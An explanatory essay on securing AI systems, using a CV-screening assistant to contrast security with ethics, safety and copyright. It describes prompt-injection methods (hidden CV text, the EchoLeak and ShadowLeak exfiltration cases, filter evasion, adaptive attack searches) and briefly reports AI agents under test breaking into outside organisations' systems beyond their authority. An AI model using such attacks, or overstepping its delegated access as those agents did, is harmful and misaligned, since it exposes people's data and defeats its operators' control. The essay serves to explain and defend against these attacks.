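# The cybersecurity of AI systems as a concern separate from ethics and intellectual property

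## What it means to secure an AI system

AI security is the protection of AI systems against people who try to manipulate them, steal from them or stop them working. It draws on two older fields. Computer security supplies most of its vocabulary and many of its tools. Adversarial machine learning, a branch of AI research, studies attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in this field from 2021 to July 2024.

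A recruiting assistant is a convenient example because the people whose documents it reads have a stake in the result. An employer might install one that reads each CV as it arrives, scores it against the job description, and emails applicants and hiring managers. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Greenhouse and Lever among the commercial hiring platforms that already include AI analysis of CVs.

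### Models and the systems around them

The assistant is built around a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The developer chooses the function and sets the weights by training. The training program feeds the function an example, compares the output with the desired one, computes the error as a single number (the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such steps, the developer deploys the model on new inputs. Whatever rule the model follows for judging a CV lies in the weights, because no programmer has written one down. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2023 that anyone who obtains a model's weights and has enough computing power can run an exact replica.

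Attackers have different access to an AI system during training than after deployment. Vassilev and colleagues explain that during training, an attacker might control some of the data, its labels, the code or the model's weights. Once the model is in service, many attackers can only send it inputs and see its outputs.

The assistant's model is a large language model, trained by its developer on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are short chunks, each with its own number. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. From a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Developers usually train such models further so that the likely continuation of a request is a useful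 reply.

Zhang and colleagues describe the prompt, the text that goes into the model, as a task instruction combined with data. For the recruiting assistant, the instruction might be to score the applicant from 0 to 100 against a list of requirements, and the data is the CV. Both enter the model as a single sequence of tokens, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, text given to a language model works as an instruction against the wishes of its operator or user.

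A language model on its own can only turn tokens into more tokens. The rest of the assistant is ordinary software. One program extracts the text from the PDF an applicant uploads, another checks which recruiter has logged in and what that person may do, and others assemble the prompt and store and display the score. To send an email, the model produces text in an agreed format, with an address, a subject and a message, and a program recognises the format and sends the mail. An AI system that acts through tools like this is an agent.

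Two employers could license the same model and end up with very different assistants, for example if one has a recruiter send each message the model drafts and the other lets messages go out unread. In *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit of AI screening of CVs, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) treat fitness for use as a property of the whole configured system, meaning its rules, prompts, permissions and form of output, rather than of the model alone. The effects of an attack likewise depend on the infrastructure around a model as well as on the model's own weaknesses.

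### What computer security protects, and from whom

Security engineers start from the concepts of asset, adversary and vulnerability, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies them to AI. An asset is something of value, such as a hiring system's weights, the CVs it stores, or the scoring that the employer relies on. An adversary is a person, group or program that deliberately tries to make a system fail or expose what it protects. A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can exploit.

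Conventional software provides clear examples of vulnerabilities. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 100-character name but never checks the length of the input. An attacker can enter a longer name that overwrites the neighbouring memory and, if carefully constructed, makes the machine run the attacker's code. The vendor can fix this with a patch, a change to the software that removes the specific vulnerability. In this case, the patch needs only a line or two of code to reject names that are too long. A flaw that the vendor does not yet know about has no patch and is called a zero-day vulnerability. Specialists disagree over whether the failures of a trained model count as vulnerabilities in this sense.

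Organisations often write a threat model before choosing defences. It describes where the system is vulnerable, who might attack it, and how likely and how damaging each attack would be. Zhang and colleagues wrote one for CV screening, in which the attacker is a job applicant who has no access to the employer's system and only assumes that some software will process his file. He has full control of the PDF, so he can set text in white on a white background, shrink it to one point, place it beyond the edge of the page, or put it in a layer that PDF viewers do not display. The program that extracts the text picks up all of this, although a human reader does not see it.

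An adversary can damage three properties of a system: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Congress wrote these into the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011), and NIST's glossary entry *INFOSEC* repeats them.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training module for data protection staff, gives the example of a model trained on medical records. An attacker who queries the model repeatedly may be able to work out private details of individual patients from its answers.

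Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys information. The standard AI example is a stop sign altered slightly so that an image classifier labels it as a speed limit sign. An input deliberately altered in this way to make a model err is called an adversarial example.

Availability means timely and reliable access for those entitled to it. In an energy-latency attack, an attacker submits inputs that make a model use far more computation than usual, which slows it down for everyone else.

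These headings date from a time when security meant protecting stored information, and they fit AI loosely in places. In the stop sign case, the attacker got the answer they wanted without changing the model's weights or code. Vassilev and colleagues therefore define an integrity violation by its result, as deliberate interference that makes the system work against its intended objectives and towards the adversary's. They also use "privacy" where older taxonomies use "confidentiality". For models that generate text or images, they add a category called misuse, which covers attacks that get round the developer's restrictions on what the model will produce.

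AI systems are also vulnerable to older kinds of attack. A thief who logs in with a recruiter's stolen password can read every CV in the database without touching the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, but an employer has to worry about them as well as attacks specific to AI.

### AI as the target and AI as the tool

The phrase "AI and cybersecurity" covers at least three activities, which news reports often fail to distinguish. NIST separated them in December 2025 in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend computer networks, and withstanding attacks that use AI. According to the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq, its concept of an AI system includes any system with AI capabilities, such as applications,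 infrastructure and whole organisations.

AI security means protecting the AI system itself from attack. For example, a job applicant might hide text in a CV to sway an employer's AI recruiting assistant. AI security is distinct from the use of AI to carry out attacks or defend against them. A criminal might use a language model to write a convincing email that tricks a recruiter into giving away her password, and the victim of such an attack need not own any AI. The employer's security staff might use a model defensively, to sort through thousands of login alerts.

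The categories overlap. The model that sorts login alerts is itself an AI system, so an intruder who learns how to get past it has attacked an AI system. Some techniques are also useful to both attackers and defenders. The EU module describes fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program many random or malformed inputs to see what breaks. AI can generate more of those inputs, which helps vendors looking for flaws to fix as well as intruders looking for a way in.

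### Four debates about one assistant

AI security is the protection of an AI system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against deliberate attack. AI safety is the prevention of harm that an AI system causes without an attacker. AI ethics is the debate over whether an AI system is fair, transparent, accountable and respectful of people's rights. The intellectual property debate concerns who owns the material that goes into a model and the resulting model, and its best-known question is whether developers may train on protected works without permission. All four issues can arise when a company automates its recruitment.

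Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message along with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise on the line garbles a few characters, the checksum Bob computes will not match the one Alice sent, and he will know that something went wrong. But the checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an attacker who changes the message, computes a new checksum for it and sends both to Bob, whose check then passes. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key known only to her and Bob.

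Some sources draw these boundaries differently. CSET and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* count reducing harm from misuse as part of AI safety, and Lin and colleagues themselves put bias under safety, while the definitions above assign it to ethics. The four debates apply to the recruiting assistant as follows.

| Debate | Question about the assistant | Who is harmed | Who must act | Remedy |
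|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Is it fair to applicants of every group? | Applicants whom it marks down for who they are | The employer, with the supplier | Audits by group, changed criteria, explanations and a route of appeal |
| Intellectual property | Did the developer train the model on protected works without permission? | Authors, publishers and other rights holders | The model's developer, and courts where the law is unclear | Licences, payment, or removal of the works from the training data |
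| Safety | Does it make mistakes when nobody provokes them? | Good candidates whom it passes over, and the employer who loses them | The supplier who builds it and the employer who sets it up | Testing, redesign and human review |
| Security | Can a candidate's hidden text control it? | Honest applicants, the employer, and anyone whose data it can send out | Whoever builds and runs the system, including security staff | Separating CV text from instructions, limits on email, detection of hidden text |

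Roy and colleagues tested working models on versions of the fairness, safety and security questions. They generated 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing particular qualifications so that they knew which CV ought to score higher, and gave the CVs to four language models whose weights anyone can download.

To test fairness, Roy and colleagues compared scores for surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the Indian constitution protects, with scores for other surnames. They found no statistically significant link between the type of surname and the score. Some individual cases still looked alarming. One model gave the same weakened CV 55 points under one surname and 78 under another. But such gaps ran in both directions, and the researchers selected these cases after seeing the results, so chance may explain them. Earlier audits of other models, which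 the researchers cite, did find racial and gender disparities, so the new result is reassuring mainly about the four models tested.

The safety problem was plainer and involved no attacker. When the models had to choose the stronger of two CVs, all four chose correctly more often if the stronger one came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. An employer who knows about the effect can run each comparison in both orders and distrust any verdict that changes with the order.

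The researchers then hid instructions in the CVs. Without special precautions, the hidden instructions worked about 96% of the time. Clearly separating the CV from the model's instructions and adding explicit rules on who could change a decision reduced that to below 6%, though the effect varied between models. The weights did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the system around the model. No test of this kind could settle questions of copyright, which depend on what the developer used for training and what the law allows.

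A recruiter could not tell from the shortlist which of these problems had occurred, because each one places a weaker candidate above a stronger one. The cause may be a surname, the order of the files or a line of white text.

Intent can be just as hard to determine. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 real CVs from the hiring platform hireEZ and found hidden injected text in about 1% of them. More than 90% of those insertions contained no explicit instruction, only material such as invisible lists of skills. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that, for ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring decisions. They also declined to assume bad faith, because some applicants may have downloaded a CV template that already contained the hidden text, which would reach the assistant even if the applicant meant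 no harm.

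## The case for treating security apart from ethics and copyright

The argument for giving AI security separate attention has four premises. First, attackers adapt to a system's defences, so a good average test result is weak evidence of how well the system will withstand them. Second, finding and fixing weaknesses takes methods and expertise that specialists in fairness or licensing seldom have. Third, if an employer removed every bias from its recruiting assistant and the developer settled every copyright claim over the training data, the assistant would still be just as vulnerable to hidden text in a CV. Fourth, an attacker who controls the assistant can undo its fairness and expose applicants' private data, despite any earlier work to protect them.

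CSET made part of this case in 2023, soon after several thousand researchers and technologists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on further AI development. Public concern had focused on jobs, models that invent facts, and the approach of human-level AI, and CSET warned readers not to forget security. It pointed to the early internet, where trust was the default and engineers later found security very hard and expensive to add.

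CSET was contrasting security with safety, as Lin and colleagues did two years later. Few authors compare security directly with ethics, and even fewer compare it with copyright, so that part of the argument depends mostly on its premises rather than on anyone's authority.

### Attackers adapt

Suppose the recruiting assistant gives a perfect score to any CV with one odd combination of fonts, and one in a million honest applicants uses that combination by chance. An employer with 50,000 applicants a year will probably never see the fault, but an applicant who knows about it can exploit it every time. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same one-in-a-million figure to explain why past failure rates are a poor guide to security.

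They also express the difference mathematically. Engineers who want to prevent accidents usually try to minimise the average loss over the inputs that a system is likely to receive. Against an attacker, they have to minimise the largest loss that any available input could cause, because the attacker will look for that input, and the largest loss can be severe even when the average is very low.

Tests of published defences support this. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer has trained it to refuse. The inventors of most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that let through as few as 1% of a fixed set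 of attacks let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. Zhan and colleagues had earlier found similar results with eight defences against indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text arrives in a document, web page or message. Their attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources it would take. A job applicant with one CV and no view of the employer's software is a much weaker attacker, but he could refine his attack on another system first. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a test in which the attacker refines a web page against one agent and then uses it unchanged on another. The same paper describes adaptive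 testing of defences for web-browsing agents as still limited in scope, so many published success rates for such defences probably overstate how well they work.

The same caution applies to the precautions that Roy and colleagues added to their CV screening. These precautions stopped most of the hidden instructions the researchers tried, but an employer cannot conclude from this how well they would work against applicants who studied them and wrote their hidden text accordingly.

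### The arithmetic of persistence

Even a defence that nearly always works may fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99.3% chance in 500.

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Attacks on software are rarely independent. If 1,000 employers use recruiting assistants, and a hidden instruction always works on ten of them and never on the rest, its measured success rate is 1%. But an applicant who sends a CV containing it to one employer 500 times still has only a 1% chance of success, because all 500 attempts will have the same result.

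An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success rises over repeated attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that an automated attacker did better when it could update a database of strategies during the test and apply what had worked in earlier scenarios to later ones. An existing attack tool broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and giving it more turns did not seem to help. The paper's adaptive attacker broke 6 of 80 with at most 25 queries to the target model.

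The formula also does not account for the defender, who may notice the third strange CV from the same address and block the sender. For this reason, CSET recommends limiting how many queries a user can make in a given period, though it does not expect such limits to stop these attacks entirely.

Measurements of persistence are therefore more useful than the formula. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, one of the newest models available, was both the most robust model tested and the strongest attacker. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% when the attacker had the largest budget.

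An employer also faces many applicants who each try once. If hidden instructions work 6% of the time and 100 applicants use them, the employer should expect about six to succeed, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Different tools and different skills

In the example of Alice and Bob, Lin and colleagues write the checksum as S = CRC(m), where m is the message and CRC is a publicly known formula. A message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), also depends on a secret key k.

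A 32-bit checksum has about four billion possible values, so a thoroughly garbled message will match by chance about once in four billion times. This protects very well against noise but not against an attacker who knows the formula and can compute a matching checksum for an altered message. A longer checksum would make accidental matches even rarer but would not slow the attacker down. With an authentication code, an attacker who knows the formula but not the key can do little better than guess.

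The comparison shows that the two problems need different tools, but not that good tools exist for AI. An authentication code would confirm that a CV came from a particular applicant and that nobody had changed it on the way. In the hiring case, however, the applicant is the attacker, so a CV containing his hidden text would pass the check.

Security work requires different skills as well as different tools. Qi and colleagues associate safety work with directly studying the damage AI does in society, which often requires social as well as technical knowledge. Security work requires threat modelling and practice in thinking like an opponent who will respond to each defence. Someone who audits hiring decisions for bias needs statistics, employment law and an understanding of how discrimination works, but these would not lead her to look for text placed beyond the edge of a PDF page.

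Institutions can overlook security when they assume that a broader heading covers it. US rules already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to ensure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, which DARPA, a military research agency, was funding separately.

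Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Meta's technical report on its language model Llama 2, where "safety" appeared 299 times and "security" appeared five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. Word counts are a crude measure, because authors can discuss an attack without using the word "security". The medical device case is better evidence, since a regulator and then a legislature concluded that the existing rules had left a gap. They filled it by making the same manufacturers responsible for security as well, which supports naming security explicitly more than it supports creating a separate institution.

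An early commentary from CSET relayed an estimate by Jason Matheny, the centre's founding director, that only about 1% of spending on AI research went to security. It gave no method for the estimate, which is now several years old. In December 2023, Sadie Creese, professor of cybersecurity at Oxford, wrote in *Why we need cybersecurity of AI* that well-developed threat detection for AI systems did not exist. Without it, she argued, an organisation could unknowingly keep using a compromised system to make decisions about people's lives.

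There is also a practical reason to keep security work separate, which is that its findings can be riskier to share. Qi and colleagues recall that American officials considering whether to share nuclear expertise with other countries often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, because information about security could reveal weaknesses in their own systems. Similarly, an employer can publish a fairness audit of its hiring assistant with little risk, but if it publishes the exact text that takes control of the assistant, some applicants will use it.

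### Fair, licensed and still open to attack

In Roy and colleagues' experiment, a lack of detectable bias did not protect models against hidden instructions. The four models that showed no significant bias by surname were the same ones that nearly always followed such instructions when the researchers took no special precautions. Likewise, filtering out all the hidden text would not help an applicant whom the model marks down because of his name.

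Copyright is a simpler case. A licence gives the developer permission to use a book or photograph but does not change the model's weights. Removing disputed works and retraining would change the weights, but the model would still process the instruction and the CV as a single sequence of tokens.

A copyright dispute can still affect who wants to attack a model. Tuovinen and Halunen (2024), in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, discuss artists who alter their images so that models trained on them go wrong. They point out that artists might still feel entitled to resist scraping even if a court declared it lawful. A licence that satisfied the artists might remove that motive, while a court victory for the developer probably would not. Neither outcome would make the model harder to attack for anyone with a different motive.

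The argument's last premise is that ethical protections depend on security. Tuovinen and Halunen give the example of data poisoning, in which an attacker places material in the training data to make the model misbehave. The attacker could introduce a bias this way, and the system would then violate fairness although its developer had done nothing unfair. Creese expected that attackers would eventually deliberately make a system behave unethically, perhaps to extort a ransom from its owner. An employer might pay a large sum to stop an intruder from making its recruiting assistant discriminate against women.

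Tuovinen and Halunen call security a "necessary-but-not-sufficient prerequisite" for several ethical principles, perhaps all of them. "Necessary" is a little too strong, because an insecure hiring assistant that nobody attacks can treat every applicant fairly for years. But the employer has no assurance that this will continue once somebody has a reason to interfere, and thousands of people have a reason to interfere in hiring.

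This dependence makes security more important, but it also gives people who work on ethics a good reason to regard security as part of their own subject.

### Security in the ethics guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 AI ethics guidelines from around the world, written by companies, governments, universities and other bodies. They coded the contents and grouped the codes into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68.

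The reviewers placed security under non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm, along with safety, precaution, protection and several other codes. It was not itself one of the eleven principles. Sixty documents featured non-maleficence, but not all of them necessarily discussed security, since a document that mentioned only preventing harm would also count. Data security also appeared under privacy.

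Tuovinen and Halunen read the review as evidence that guideline writers usually see security as an enabling requirement. On this view, people want security because it protects something else they value, such as privacy or physical safety. The review mentions a parallel argument about transparency, which some scholars regard as a condition that helps or hinders ethical practice, not as an ethical principle in its own right. Yet transparency headed the list, so a requirement can evidently have its own heading even if it is a means to other ends.

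The headings also depend on who does the grouping. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compares 36 prominent documents and identifies eight themes, including "safety and security". *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) puts "security and safety" under doing no harm, but lists "technical robustness and safety" under competence.

The 84-document review is weak evidence for separation, because it shows that people who write about AI ethics had included security for years, though not always in much detail. Tuovinen and Halunen note that the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles call for systems to be safe and secure throughout their lifetime without discussing what those words mean. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines in general didn't fully connect their principles to requirements that someone could carry out. An engineer who has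 to defend a recruiting assistant needs to know which inputs to distrust and which actions to restrict, and she can't learn that from a principle of doing no harm.

Tuovinen and Halunen also note that ethics guidelines treat security mainly as an obligation to the people a system affects, while the organisation that runs the system traditionally thinks first of its own assets. Supporters of separation seldom mention that an employer's security staff, if they worked entirely apart from anyone concerned with ethics, might guard the scoring formula closely and care much less about an applicant's medical history.

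### Managing the two together

Qi and colleagues describe the differences between safety and security at length and use them to argue for managing both together. Lin and colleagues also recommend a unified framework. Much of the disagreement disappears once separate analysis and separate management are treated as different proposals. An employer can make one committee responsible for its AI assistant and still require that committee to consider separately what could happen by accident and what an opponent could do.

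Companies and researchers disagree on how far to separate even the analysis of AI security from that of AI safety. The networking company Cisco, which sells security products, describes the two as complementary parts of one risk framework in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions of safety and security.

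By contrast, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) does not sort requirements for agents under the two headings. Its example is a shop that requires approval for refunds above $50. A fraudster might trick the shop's agent into breaking this rule, or the agent might break it by mistake, and the shop loses the money either way. Ordinary software that blocks any unapproved refund above $50 prevents both.

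This is a good argument against building every protection twice, and the shop needs only one rule. The distinction still matters when the shop tests that rule. Honest customers will rarely ask for three $40 refunds on a $120 purchase, so a test based on normal requests may never include this case. A fraudster who knows the limit will think of it quickly, so someone has to test the rule with fraudsters in mind.

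Research on agents suggests that work on accidental failures and work on attacks overlap little in practice. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) deliberately groups the two in a single dimension, on the ground that both determine what an agent can acceptably do. Yet of the 61 papers it classifies in that dimension, 23 cover accidental failures, 29 cover attacks and only nine cover both. The split may partly reflect habit, since researchers trained in different departments tend to write different papers whether or not the problems require it.

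Security and ethical aims can conflict, as a later section discusses. This adds to the case for managing them jointly, because teams that never meet cannot settle a trade-off between the two.

### The renaming of the UK institute

Some critics fear that a security label will crowd out other concerns. Their main example is the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates advanced models. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute's concerns were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

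The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) reported objections from two organisations. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed and said it was unclear whether the government had any other plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the change downgraded ethical considerations.

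The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised a different objection, that the new remit covers only harms with a clear perpetrator and leaves out systems that malfunction when nobody is attacking them. It compared focusing on misuse alone to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring the aeroplane's condition.

Kyle replied that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also said that the country could not ignore risks from the models themselves, which partly answers the aeroplane comparison.

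Hogarth's account is hard to reconcile with the institute's original purpose. When Rishi Sunak set it up as prime minister in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. By that standard, the government did narrow the institute's stated scope. Whether applicants or anyone else lost protection depends on how much work the institute had been doing on bias, and on whether other programmes made up for the change. The Fairness Innovation Challenge funds remedies for bias, which is different from testing the leading models.

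The renaming is only an indirect test of the case for AI security. Most of the institute's listed concerns involve people who use AI to attack others, whereas AI security means protecting the AI system itself, so the institute could still give too little attention to AI security despite its new name. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, bases its criticism on this difference. It objects that the government was moving towards using advanced models in defence although the models have cyber vulnerabilities of their own.

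The four premises don't require anyone to stop working on bias. But the British case shows that a minister can announce a focus on security and an end to a focus on bias in the same press release, and supporters of separate treatment have to address that.

### When no person intends the attack

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, and all their examples of malicious actors (criminals, hostile states, hackers and insiders) are human.

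Intent has never been easy to establish. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which ordinary users give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users deliberately prompted to produce offensive remarks in 2016. The applicant with the downloaded CV template is a similar case.

A harder case arose in 2026, when AI developers disclosed that agents under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations, which nobody had meant them to attack. These were security incidents for the organisations, which had to find out how an intruder had got in. They were also unintended harm from the developers' own systems, which Lin and colleagues' definition would class as a safety failure. The motives of the people involved don't settle which classification should govern the response.

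One solution is to define security by permission instead of intent. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) adds further properties for agents to confidentiality, integrity and availability. One of them, action and authorisation integrity, requires an agent to act within the authority that people have delegated to it. An agent that breaks into an outside company has exceeded its authority, and an investigator can establish this without deciding whether the agent or any person intended the break-in.

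The permission test covers some cases that the intent test excludes, but it also misses some. If the recruiting assistant has permission only to read files and deletes a folder by mistake, that counts as a security failure. But when it gives 95 points to a CV with white text, it has done only what its employer authorised it to do, which is to score CVs. To cover that case, the same taxonomy needs another property, which requires an agent to interpret instructions according to their source and that source's authority. The taxonomy also defines goal integrity as freedom from "adversarial redirection", which makes the definition depend on an adversary again.

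The 2026 incidents weaken the definition more than they weaken the premise about adaptation. An average-case test is inadequate against a search for an input or route that works, and an agent can search this way without malice on anyone's part. If an agent keeps trying ways around a barrier until it gets through, the engineers who built the barrier face the same problem as with a human intruder, and they need to test it against the worst route the agent could find.

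## Prompt injection and the missing boundary between instructions and data

Recruitment software takes in names, addresses, covering letters and CVs from strangers, and some of this text may be hostile. A conventional database can store and search hostile text without any risk of executing it as instructions, provided its developers use a standard technique. There is no equivalent technique for language models, and this is the clearest difference between securing an AI system and securing conventional software.

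### A hostile name in a database

Most business databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose an application form asks for a name, and the site then checks whether that person has applied before. A carelessly written program pastes the name between quotation marks inside a command and sends it to the database, which uses the quotation marks to tell where the name starts and ends. An applicant who types a quotation mark can end the name early, and the database will read the rest of his entry as part of the command. He could use this to copy or delete every applicant's record. Security engineers call this attack SQL injection. The same bug can make the form fail for an applicant named O'Brien, because the database can read the apostrophe as a closing quotation mark.

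The remedy is a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database determines which table to search and what to compare, and that structure cannot change afterwards. The program then sends the name separately, as a value for the placeholder. If the applicant has typed quotation marks and commands, the database searches for that exact text as a name, finds no match and returns an empty list.

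This works without the developer having to recognise hostile text or predict future attacks, because the name can only be data.

### Hidden text in a CV

Suppose an applicant adds a line of white text to his CV telling the recruiting assistant to approve him. The model receives this line in the same sequence of tokens as the employer's instruction to score the CV, and the line can affect the model's output just as the instruction can. If the hidden line makes a high score the most likely continuation, the applicant gets a high score.

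No step in this process settles what the task is before the CV arrives. Developers can put markers around the CV, and many models use reserved tokens to show where the operator's text ends and other text begins. But the markers are tokens like any others, and the model has only a learned tendency to treat the text between them differently.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the best-known statement of this problem, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. In it David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection may have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection, because a language model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection as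 they can SQL injection. He had noticed that many security professionals assumed the two attacks were alike, which would imply that someone will eventually find a comparable fix.

That claim is hedged and limited to current language models, and it is based more on how they work than on a count of failed defences. A better model might not remove a further difficulty, which is that the data has to influence the answer. A name typed into a form should not affect what a database does, but an assistant that scores CVs is useless if the CV doesn't affect the score. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not settle how much the data may influence the answer.

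### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an idea from 1988, when the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) on a shared computer whose operator billed people for using it. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected folder that also held the billing records, so it had permission to write there. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

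Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the operator and the user, and used the operator's authority to carry out the user's request. Engineers can fix the compiler by having it use the operator's permission only for the statistics, and the user's permission for any file the user names.

The recruiting assistant is in a similar position. It can read every CV in the database and send email from the company's address, which an applicant can't do. If the applicant's hidden text steers the assistant, he can act with its authority. But Hardy's compiler received the file name as a separate input, so a programmer could write a rule about it. A language model receives the employer's request and the applicant's in the same sequence, and can't reliably distinguish them. David C concludes that organisations should stop looking for a complete fix and instead reduce the likelihood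 and impact of attacks. He writes that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

In June 2025, Aim Security published EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails and files. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents, and the email's text could make it put information from those documents in the web address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker without a click from the employee. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers worded their email to get past it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

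In September, Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in one email could make the agent collect personal details from other emails and send them to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not see it on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

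Researchers demonstrated both attacks, and neither disclosure described an actual theft. In both cases the assistant had access to data that the outsider did not.

### Attackers with large and small budgets

Some defences try to make the model, or another model in front of it, separate instructions from data. This section first describes how researchers have tested these defences, then discusses each one.

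Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with adapted attacks, which beat most of them more than 90% of the time. They repeatedly proposed a hostile text, tried it on the defended model and used the result to write a better one. They did this in four ways. The first used gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the model's output. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that worked. The third had a model produce variations on the most successful texts, generation after generation. The fourth was an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

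For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed and benchmarks that suited that defence. The results therefore show that a defence can fail, but they can't be used to rank the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors collectively succeeded on every one.

A job applicant usually cannot recruit 500 helpers, but *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a much cheaper attack. The attacker cannot see inside the model and does not know which defence is in place. A commercial language model drafts a hostile text and revises it based on how many times it worked, for six rounds in all. *AutoDojo* tests this attack against ten defences and five models, mainly on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as paying bills and answering messages. The attacker still needs to know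 how often the attack succeeds. A fraudster who diverts payments can count them as they arrive, but a job applicant gets much less feedback.

### Filters, training and markers

A filter is a program, often a small trained model, that checks text for injected instructions before the main model reads it. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The texts that worked often looked like routine office procedure, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also stop a lot of legitimate text. Ma and colleagues found that with PIGuard or another filter in place, every model completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed harmless text that the agent needed. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 28% of those from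 the cheap adaptive attacker.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one component among several, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. Lists of forbidden phrases are less useful because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword an attack.

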